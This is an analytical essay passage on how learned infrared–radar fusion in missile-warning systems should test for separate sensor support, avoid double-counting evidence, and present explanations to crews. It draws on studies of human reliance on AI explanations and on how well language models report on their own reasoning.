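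A weakness of the second condition is that sensor-alone outputs include the starting log-odds, which represent how likely an attack was before any data arrived. Suppose somebody raises the starting log-odds from −6 to −3 during a crisis. If the model adds this change to the sensor-alone outputs, those in alarm C rise to +2 and +1.5, the same as in A, and alarm C would then pass the second condition without any change in the sensor data.

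To avoid this, developers could apply the requirement to what each sensor adds, *I* − *N* and *R* − *N*. With starting log-odds of −6 and a threshold of 0, each sensor has to add at least 6. The sensors add 8 and 7.5 in alarm A, 9 and 1 in B, and 5 and 4.5 in C. Only A would pass, and changing the starting log-odds would not affect the result.

This version also lets us calculate how much protection the test gives. Adding 6 to the log-odds corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 403. If a sensor's likelihood ratios are correct, they average 1 over cases without an attack, so a ratio of 403 or more can occur in at most 1 in 403 of those cases. If the two sensors' errors are unrelated, both can reach that ratio in at most about 1 in 163,000 of those cases. An alert based only on the fused score requires a *combined* ratio of 403, so its limit is 1 in 403. If the sensors always made the same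 errors, the test would not improve on that limit.

### When agreement is not confirmation

Two detectors can agree because both processed the same observation. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robots that work alongside people. It proves that no rule given only the numerical outputs can distinguish two readings of one camera image from readings of two separate images. The rule also needs a record of where each output came from.

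Their method groups outputs that share an origin. For each possible action, it takes the lowest support within each group and adds these values across groups. In one experiment, copying each output up to eight times changed none of the robot system's 720 decisions.

They also found that a system's accuracy is not enough to tell whether it has counted its evidence correctly. In 4 of 12 tests, treating copies as separate sources improved the system's average probability scores but made the system worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be wrong. A fused warning model could likewise perform well in tests while counting some of its evidence twice.

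The false alarm of June 1980 shows how this could mislead a crew. SAC and the National Military Command Center both had displays of a missile attack, but the data came from the same equipment at NORAD. The random errors helped because they made the displays disagree. If the chip had sent the same false number to every command post, the displays would have matched even though they had a single source.

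Satellites and radars are separate sources, but a satellite detection can still influence the radar report. To limit this, developers could let the satellite direct the radar's search but apply the same standard for a radar track whether or not it did so. They should also record which searches a satellite directed. Even then, as Jin and colleagues caution, separate origins do not prove that two sources are statistically independent.

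The standalone detectors need to be independent of the fused model too. If developers train all three on the same simulated attacks, a flaw in the simulator could affect them all. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a simple, conventional LiDAR detector runs alongside a car's machine-learning system. The detector checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

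A conventional radar tracker with a similar guarantee would suit missile warning. Its guaranteed region would show when the lack of a radar detection is evidence against an attack, so the tracker would help with both the coverage and standalone-detector conditions.

Such a check can reduce performance. In an earlier version of the car system, the simple detector could respond to a missed obstacle only by bringing the car to a full stop, which hurt performance considerably even when the machine-learning system had no faults. Bansal and colleagues reduced the problem by first having the machine-learning system replan within limits set by the simple detector. For a warning system, the equivalent of a full stop would be suppressing every alert that failed the test.

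### Faint signals that need both sensors

Alarm C has to fail the test, but if the model's probabilities are correct, 19 out of 20 alarms with the same fused score are real. Strictly requiring separate support from each sensor would therefore discard the faint signals that learned fusion is most useful for combining.

Radar engineers faced this trade-off long before learned fusion. Conventional processing applies a threshold to the sensor's signal, discards everything below it and tracks what remains. *Track-before-detect* methods use the unthresholded data, so a signal too faint to cross the threshold at any one moment can still build up into a track. *A Multi-Target Track-Before-Detect Particle Filter Using Superpositional Data in Non-Gaussian Noise* (2020) states that the conventional approach degrades severely when the signal is weak relative to the noise. *Association-Based Track-Before-Detect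 with Object Contribution Probabilities* (2025) notes that an early detection step can lose information.

Examples from driving are similar. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) shows a fused camera and LiDAR model detecting a distant car partly hidden by a fence. Such a car is difficult to detect with LiDAR alone because few laser points reach it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), randomly removing 90 percent of the LiDAR points made a LiDAR-only setup miss almost every object in a scene. Adding a clear camera image recovered some of the missed objects. These are selected scenes, so they show that fusion can help but not how often.

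Benchmark scores give a better idea of how much performance is lost by keeping detectors separate. Cao and colleagues report a score of 65.5 out of 100 for their LiDAR detector and 55.0 for their camera detector. Combining the scores of separate detectors gave 66.7, while four learned fusion models scored between 67.3 and 72.1, which is 0.6 to 5.4 points higher.

De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues (2026), in *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection*, made a similar comparison for drones. One detector, given a single image that combined visible light and infrared, found 83 percent of the drones. Two separate detectors, with their results merged afterward, found 77 percent and needed about twice as much computation. The merged result kept only the higher of the two confidence scores, so agreement between the detectors never raised confidence, and a better merging rule might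 have closed part of the gap. The separate detectors had the advantage of working when the two images were misaligned.

Requiring both sensors to detect a missile reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the two basic voting rules, AND and OR. Suppose each sensor detects 90 percent of attacks and gives a false detection in 1 of 1,000 quiet cases, and that their errors are unrelated. If both must detect a missile (AND), the system catches 81 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of 1,000,000 quiet cases. If either is enough (OR), it catches 99 percent and gives a false alarm in about 1 of 500.

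There is still a good argument for treating alarms A and C differently, even if both fused scores are accurate on average. In alarm A, either sensor's evidence would justify the alarm if the other's turned out to be worthless. Alarm C is justified only if the evidence from both sensors is sound and the model, which learned to combine the two from simulated attacks, did so correctly. Fusion alone does not protect against bad evidence from one sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues showed in *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023) that tampering with one sensor's input can be enough to change a fused detector's output.

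The test therefore seems better suited to describing an alert than to blocking it. An alert like C could go forward with a note that neither sensor supports it alone. Such an alert may be enough to act on in theater warning, and in strategic warning the note would at least prevent anyone from presenting C as confirmed by two sensors.

### Adding up evidence from separate detectors

A warning system can combine faint signals and still show what each sensor contributed. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, present a method called ProbEn that does this with separate detectors for visible and thermal images. It uses the same additive form of Bayes' rule as the invented warning model, with the same independence assumption, but works from the detectors' own outputs. The probability of an attack given both sensors' data is proportional to:

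P(attack | infrared) × P(attack | radar) / P(attack)

The division is necessary because each detector's output already includes the starting probability, which would otherwise count twice. In log-odds the rule is:

*B* = *I* + *R* − *N*

Here *I* and *R* are the outputs of standalone detectors, and *N* is the starting log-odds. If the detectors gave the values in alarm C, the combined score would be −1 − 1.5 + 6 = 3.5, or a probability of 97 percent. The system would report an attack even though neither detector would do so alone. The crew could see that infrared added 5 to the log-odds and radar added 4.5. These contributions are exact for the combining rule and need no reference inputs, and a sensor with no data adds zero.

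This only works if the detectors pass on their scores. If each one reported only "missile" or "no missile", alarm C would produce two reports of "no missile" and the faint evidence would be lost. When only yes/no reports are available, the best rule under independence is a weighted sum that gives more weight to the more reliable sensors, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains.

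Subtracting *N* matters much more in missile warning than in the tests by Chen and colleagues, who found that treating all types of object as equally likely worked well enough. In alarm C, leaving out the subtraction would give log-odds of −2.5, or a probability of 8 percent, and the system would not report an attack. The opposite error could occur if developers trained both detectors on data in which half the cases were attacks. The outputs would then start from 0 instead of −6, the two scores would add up to 9.5, and the system would report near-certainty unless it added the real starting log-odds back in.

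ProbEn performed well at finding pedestrians. The measure was an average miss rate, where lower is better.

| Method | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Visible-light detector alone | 18.7% |
| Thermal detector alone | 19.0% |
| Average of the two detectors' scores | 19.4% |
| Learned model that merges features from both images | 14.5% |
| The higher of the two detectors' scores | 10.8% |
| ProbEn | 8.5% |

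Averaging did badly because a less confident detector pulls the score down even when both detectors found the pedestrian. If one detector gives 80 percent and the other 70 percent, the average is 75 percent, but ProbEn gives 90 percent when the starting probability is 50 percent.

However, separate detectors did not beat the best learned model in the comparison, which had a miss rate of 6.5 percent. Chen and colleagues got the lowest rate, 5.1 percent, by using ProbEn to combine that model with the two separate detectors. The three were clearly not independent, since the learned model used the same kinds of image as the other two. The result shows that ProbEn can improve detection even when its main assumption, independence, is false, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are correct, which a missile-warning crew would need.

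The independence assumption can fail badly when there are harmless launches, because a test launch or space launch produces both a plume and a radar track. Suppose that 1 in 100 cases without an attack is a harmless launch, that both sensors detect every launch, and that they never detect anything else. Each sensor's detection is then 100 times as likely with an attack as without one, which adds 4.6 to the log-odds. The rule gives −6 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 3.2, or a 96 percent chance of attack. But once one sensor has detected a launch, the other is certain to detect it too, so the second detection adds nothing. The correct result is −6 + 4.6 = −1.4, or 20 percent.

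The test for separate support would prevent the error in this example, because each sensor alone also gives only 20 percent. A learned model trained on enough harmless launches could give the correct score too. Developers could instead keep the additive rule but apply it to three possibilities (attack, harmless launch and no launch), so that a second detection would confirm the launch without making it look more hostile.

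A learned model's interaction term can be a correction of this kind. In alarm A, the additive rule would give 9.5, but the model gives 7. The difference of −2.5 might mean that the model learned to allow for overlapping evidence, or it might be an accident of training, and the crew could not tell which from the number alone. Some methods fall between assuming full independence and assuming full overlap. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) mentions one that separates errors known to be independent from errors whose relationship is unknown.

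The additive rule also requires both detectors to be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 80 percent of the events they score at 80 percent are real. Chen and colleagues found it crucial to calibrate the detectors' scores before combining them. Missile-warning developers could use only simulated data to check calibration for attacks.

Other faults can affect both the additive rule and the test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy can fail when software delays or freezes the data before fusion, or when a calibration error shifts a sensor's measurements while the sensor still appears healthy. For example, a frozen radar feed could keep showing an old track. Matching the two reports in time and position would catch some of these faults, but not one that shifted both sensors' clocks or coordinates together.

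*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) recommends either verifying that redundant channels are independent or including their dependence in the statistics. Real warning records can help with the part of this problem that matters most for false alarms, because they contain many false detections from which analysts can count how often infrared and radar err together. But confirming a joint error rate as low as 1 in 163,000 would be slow. At the early-1980 rate of almost twelve routine missile display conferences a day, collecting that many cases would take nearly 38 years.

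## Whether crews would read an attribution correctly

A note that neither sensor alone supports an alert helps a crew only if it arrives in time and the crew understands it. Delivering it in time is the easier part, but how people use explanations of a model's output is much less certain. The closest experiments tested clinicians, volunteers and military cadets rather than warning crews.

### What fits into the warning time

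The Defense Innovation Unit wants fused alerts within five seconds of receiving the data. If one run of the model took the full five seconds, the runs with infrared alone and radar alone would add ten seconds, or almost nothing if they ran at the same time on separate processors. The run with neither sensor can be done in advance because, with a fixed "absent" marker as the reference input, its output is the same for every alert.

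Generating a counterfactual takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, which Hasić and colleagues describe as "favoring offline auditing". Although 71 seconds is only 4 percent of an ICBM's 30-minute flight, some decisions come very early. In June 1980, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes. New sensor data would also keep arriving during the search for a counterfactual, so the explanation could describe an alert that had already changed. On chest X-rays, the search failed to change the classifier's answer in 1.5 percent of cases.

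A live display could therefore show each sensor's status, the output computed from each sensor alone, the fused score and the standalone detectors' reports. Counterfactual searches, attributions for small pieces of the data and tests in which the sensors conflict belong in audits before deployment and after each update.

Reading an explanation may take longer than computing it. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of AI assistance for computer security, people judged whether alerts about network traffic were real intrusions, using charts of the relevant features and AI-generated explanations. Even after half an hour of practice, they took 142 to 187 seconds on average, depending on the version of the tool. A few numbers about two sensors would be much quicker to read than a set of charts, but an explanation of several paragraphs might not be.

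### When the model is wrong

The main reason to show an explanation is to help people notice a faulty output. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, and some included a picture showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

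Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. The explanatory pictures for a biased model could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a strong clue that the model was unreliable. A modality share would give a crew much less to go on, since it doesn't show what the model responded to within the radar or infrared data.

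*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found a related problem. People classified reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found similar results for explanations in prose. It compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by explanations from a language model, some of them written to be persuasive. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they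 made this distinction best when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive version also made them much slower, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose the right option 65.5 percent of the time on their own and 72.3 percent after seeing an AI suggestion with an explanation. The suggestion and explanation appeared together, so the suggestion alone may have produced the whole gain. Many participants spent very little time on the explanations and missed an attention check hidden in them. Participants took about 54 percent as long to decide when the AI's suggestion matched their first choice as when it didn't.

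That last result is worrying for missile warning, because the dangerous case is a false alarm that fits what the crew already suspects. During a crisis, a crew expecting an attack might glance at an explanation that matched their expectation and accept it. None of these experiments involved a team with procedures and regular drills, which might make people check more carefully, but none involved the fear and time pressure of a possible nuclear attack either.

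### Cadets with seven seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) came closer to a military setting. The study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on ten pictures of aircraft. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side. In all but one condition, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, labelled as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

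The cadets were compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was "extensively tested" (8.5 percent) as when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human. In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials.

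Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education may have helped. This is encouraging, but the groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft and the public 52 percent, about the rate expected from guessing between two answers. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to change their answer. The label was also unrelated to whether the recommendation was right, so using it could not improve anyone's score, whereas a testing record for real equipment should be informative.

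The cadets took part for a little course credit and received advice without explanations. The study therefore shows how future officers respond to advice under time pressure, but it did not test whether an attribution would help them reject bad advice.

Missile warning also encourages overreliance because nearly every hour is quiet, so a good model would be right almost all the time. Stein, in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, summarizes evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear safety that experts working with highly accurate automation check less for themselves and become less likely to notice when it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that likewise found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

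Rejecting a correct assessment can be just as deadly as trusting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. A display that made crews suspicious of every alert would therefore also be unsafe.

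### Three alarms with the same shares

Suppose a crew sees "infrared 52%, radar 48%" beside a fused score of 99.9 percent. The next table shows three invented alarms that would all produce this display. The first is alarm A from the previous section. The starting log-odds (−6) and alert threshold (0) are unchanged.

| What the sensors contributed | Infrared alone | Radar alone | Both | Separate support? |
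|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | +2 (88%) | +1.5 (82%) | +7 (99.9%) | yes |
| Neither sensor is enough | −1 (27%) | −1.5 (18%) | +7 (99.9%) | no |
| Radar's evidence cancels out | +7 (99.9%) | −6 (0.2%) | +7 (99.9%) | no |

The first two alarms have exactly the same Shapley values, 6.75 for infrared and 6.25 for radar. This is no coincidence. The two values always add up to *B* − *N*, and subtracting one from the other gives:

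infrared's value − radar's value = *I* − *R*

For a given fused score and starting point, the shares depend only on the difference between the radar-alone and infrared-alone outputs. Raising or lowering both outputs by the same amount can therefore move both across the alert threshold without changing the shares.

In the third alarm, infrared adds 13 to the log-odds, while one part of the radar data adds 6 and another subtracts 6. Radar's Shapley value is zero, but MM-SHAP sums absolute values and would count 12 for radar, so the shares would again be 52 percent for infrared and 48 percent for radar.

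A crew could misread the display in at least three ways. The most natural mistake is probably to take a nearly even split as agreement between the sensors. Hasić and colleagues warn that such shares "measure magnitude, not positive support". If infrared adds 10 and radar adds 2, the shares are 83 and 17 percent and the fused score is 99.8 percent. If radar instead subtracts 2, the shares are the same, but the fused score is 88 percent and the radar data count against an attack.

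Crews might also misread the shares as probabilities, taking "radar 48%" to mean that the radar data are about as good as a coin toss. In the table, the probability of attack from radar alone is 82 percent, 18 percent or 0.2 percent. A crew that made this mistake could doubt a well-supported alert or give some weight to radar data that support nothing.

The most serious error is reading the split as *independent confirmation*, and crews trained to look for two sources may be especially prone to it. Only the first alarm has separate support. Even for that alarm, crews can't tell from the 48 percent whether a satellite report influenced the radar's search, or whether the radar supplied real data or was wrongly credited when it had supplied none.

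None of the experiments with clinicians, volunteers or cadets used modality shares, so these misreadings are predictions. Researchers could easily test them by showing trained operators the three alarms with different displays, giving them a short time limit and asking which sensors would justify the alert on their own.

### Showing each sensor's verdict

The display could instead show the assessment each sensor would produce alone. For the first alarm, it would read "infrared alone: attack, 88%; radar alone: attack, 82%; both: 99.9%". For the second, it would show "no attack" for each sensor alone. For the third, it would show "attack" for infrared alone and "no attack" for radar alone. A crew could tell the three alarms apart without knowing what a Shapley value is.

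When a sensor has detected nothing, the display should show whether there was no data, the missile was not yet in view, or the sensor searched and found nothing. The standalone detectors' reports should be on a separate line, because the sensor-alone outputs all come from the same fused model. Otherwise a crew might count two outputs of one faulty model as two independent assessments.

Verdicts could also lead a crew to dismiss an alert. The second alarm is the clearest example, because two verdicts of "no attack" beside a score of 99.9 percent look like a malfunction. If the model's probabilities are correct, though, 999 out of 1,000 such alarms are real. Operators would need to learn in training that two weak signals can add up to a strong one, and that averaging 27 and 18 percent is the wrong way to combine them.

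Agahi thinks AI could improve how early-warning data is processed, verified and presented. Slovic and Lin (2026) are more worried, arguing in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their existing blind spots. Both could be right, depending on how much the display contains. Few people could interpret attribution shares, interaction terms and uncertainty intervals in two minutes, so these numbers should probably stay off the live screen.

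How the crew gets the information may matter as much as what it contains. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce overreliance get people to check an output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely. A warning display could show the standalone reports first and ask the operator to record a judgment before the fused score appears. This would add a few seconds, but the operator's first judgment would not depend on the fused model.

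### Reports written by language models

Instead of numbers, a system could give the crew a short written explanation. Kamalov tested this in the dementia study by having four language models turn attributions into reports of up to 200 words for a doctor. Three were small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which anyone can download and run, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each wrote 12,800 reports about 40 patients, using different combinations of instructions, hidden tests and methods for handling the missing data.

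The table shows how often the reports mentioned that a test was missing, and how often they were right about whether getting it would change the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points.

| Instructions | Absence acknowledged, open-weight | Right about the missing test, open-weight | Absence acknowledged, Sonnet 5.5 | Right about the missing test, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of absent tests | 48% | 39% | 90% | 17% |
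| Prompt names the absent tests | 88% | 27% | 88% | 6% |
| Template with fixed fields | 85% | 41% | 95% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked and revised | 84% | 69% | 95% | 99.9% |

Naming the absent tests greatly improved the open-weight models' reports and made them about twenty times less likely to cite an absent test as evidence. A similar safeguard would be easy to add to missile warning, since the software that writes the explanation can receive the radar's status along with the attributions.

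As a side effect, the instruction sometimes led the smallest models to report a test as unavailable when none was missing. When every test was present, 3 percent of the open-weight models' reports contained this error. It never occurred with the template, which had a field for absent tests that the model could fill with "none".

Claims about what a missing test would change were much less reliable, because the attributions do not contain that information. The open-weight models said in 71 percent of these claims that the missing test would change the assessment, but it did so in 26 percent of cases. Sonnet 5.5 erred the other way, saying in 76 percent of its claims that the test would not change the assessment and missing many of the cases in which it did. In a warning center, a similar mistake would be to state confidently that radar confirmation would not change the assessment, which could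 persuade a crew to stop waiting for it.

The near-perfect score in the last row depended on data that a warning crew would not have. Kamalov checked each claim by restoring the hidden test and rerunning the prediction, which a crew could not do before the radar data existed. Software could instead run the fused model on hypothetical radar results. In the invented model with an infrared term of +9, it could show that the score is 95 percent now, would rise above 99.99 percent if radar found a clear track, and would fall to 29 percent if a radar that detects 98 percent of missiles searched the right place and found nothing. The crew would then know which radar results to wait for, and the software would not need a language model.

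Errors about direction would also be dangerous, since a crew might read in a report that radar supported an attack when it counted against one. Of 50 open-weight reports that a physician reviewed, 27 contained at least one claim that contradicted the attribution or misstated a fact about the patient. The automatic checker flagged none of them, so checking and revising the reports did not make such claims more accurate. Sonnet 5.5 did far better, with 2 contradictions in 4,228 claims, although other Anthropic models judged the claims.

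Phantom attribution carried over into the written reports. Kamalov reports that each "unit" of it doubled the odds that a claim cited an absent test as evidence, but a unit is the full range from 0 to 100 percent of the attribution. A rise from 5 percent, the lowest average share with one test absent, to 45 percent, the highest with all four absent, would raise the odds by only about a third. Telling the language model which tests are absent has a far larger effect. Kamalov did not measure whether any of the reports helped doctors make better decisions.

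### Asking the model about itself

If a multimodal language model does the fusion, a crew could ask it whether radar mattered. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (September 2026), Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim tested whether such answers are true. They gave ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only one of two inputs. Each model answered a question, predicted what it would answer with the other input restored, and said whether the input it had was sufficient. They then supplied the missing input and compared the results.

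| Task | Median share of answers the models expected to change | Median share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying films from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Questions about a driving scene from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Maximum flow through a network, shown as text and as a picture | 0% | 34.4% |
| Whether a function is odd or even, shown as text and as a picture | 0% | 7.4% |

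Each model did each task with one input missing and then with the other, for 80 combinations in all. In 78 of them, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. The prompt had told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing, which may have encouraged them to repeat it. Removing that line for two models raised the share of answers they expected to change on the film task from 10.3 to 32.0 percent, still well below the share that did change.

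A model's statement that it needed more evidence was usually reliable. On the film task, when a model's output described its input as insufficient, restoring the missing input changed the answer 77.6 percent of the time. But only 13.9 percent of the answers that changed had come with this warning. A crew could therefore reasonably act on a statement that radar data is needed, but should not rely much on a statement that infrared is sufficient.

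Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with each one alone, which is close to the test for separate support. On the network problems, the models' answers implied that either input would have been enough in 88.3 percent of cases. The actual figure was 54.6 percent, even though the text and the picture contained the same information. A warning model that made this error would report far more separate support than existed. On the driving questions, the error went in the opposite direction. The models' answers implied that either set of cameras would have been enough in 41.3 percent of cases, when the actual figure was 59.3 percent.

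The driving task, where the researchers knew which set of cameras showed the evidence for each answer, also produced the best result for self-explanation. When a model named one set as decisive, it was right 97.3 percent of the time. Removing one set at a time was right in 86.9 percent of the cases where it identified a single decisive set. There were only 55 questions, but this suggests that a model can be good at saying where the evidence is and still be poor at predicting how it would answer without that evidence. For the crew's question, rerunning the model with one sensor's data is more reliable than asking it.

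### Review before use

Crews can't discover these problems during an alert, so someone has to look for them beforehand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every country with nuclear weapons to conduct regular *fail-safe reviews* that cover AI. In these reviews, independent experts check how well a country has protected its nuclear weapons and related systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The organization warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that governments can adequately test and validate them.

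The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) predicts that the use of modern machine learning in these systems will keep growing, because it can assess enormous amounts of intelligence data very quickly. In 1980, crews checked an assessment against the underlying sensor data, which would be harder to do with more data processed at higher speed.

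A fail-safe review of a fused warning model could test the crew and the display as well as the software. Reviewers could run drills in which some alerts are wrong in known ways, such as a frozen radar feed, an infrared detection of sun glare or a model that ignores radar. They could compare how often crews catch the fault when shown the fused score alone, attribution shares, or separate radar and infrared verdicts. The drills should also include simulated attacks too faint for either sensor to establish alone, because a display that helps crews reject false alarms might also lead them to reject those attacks.
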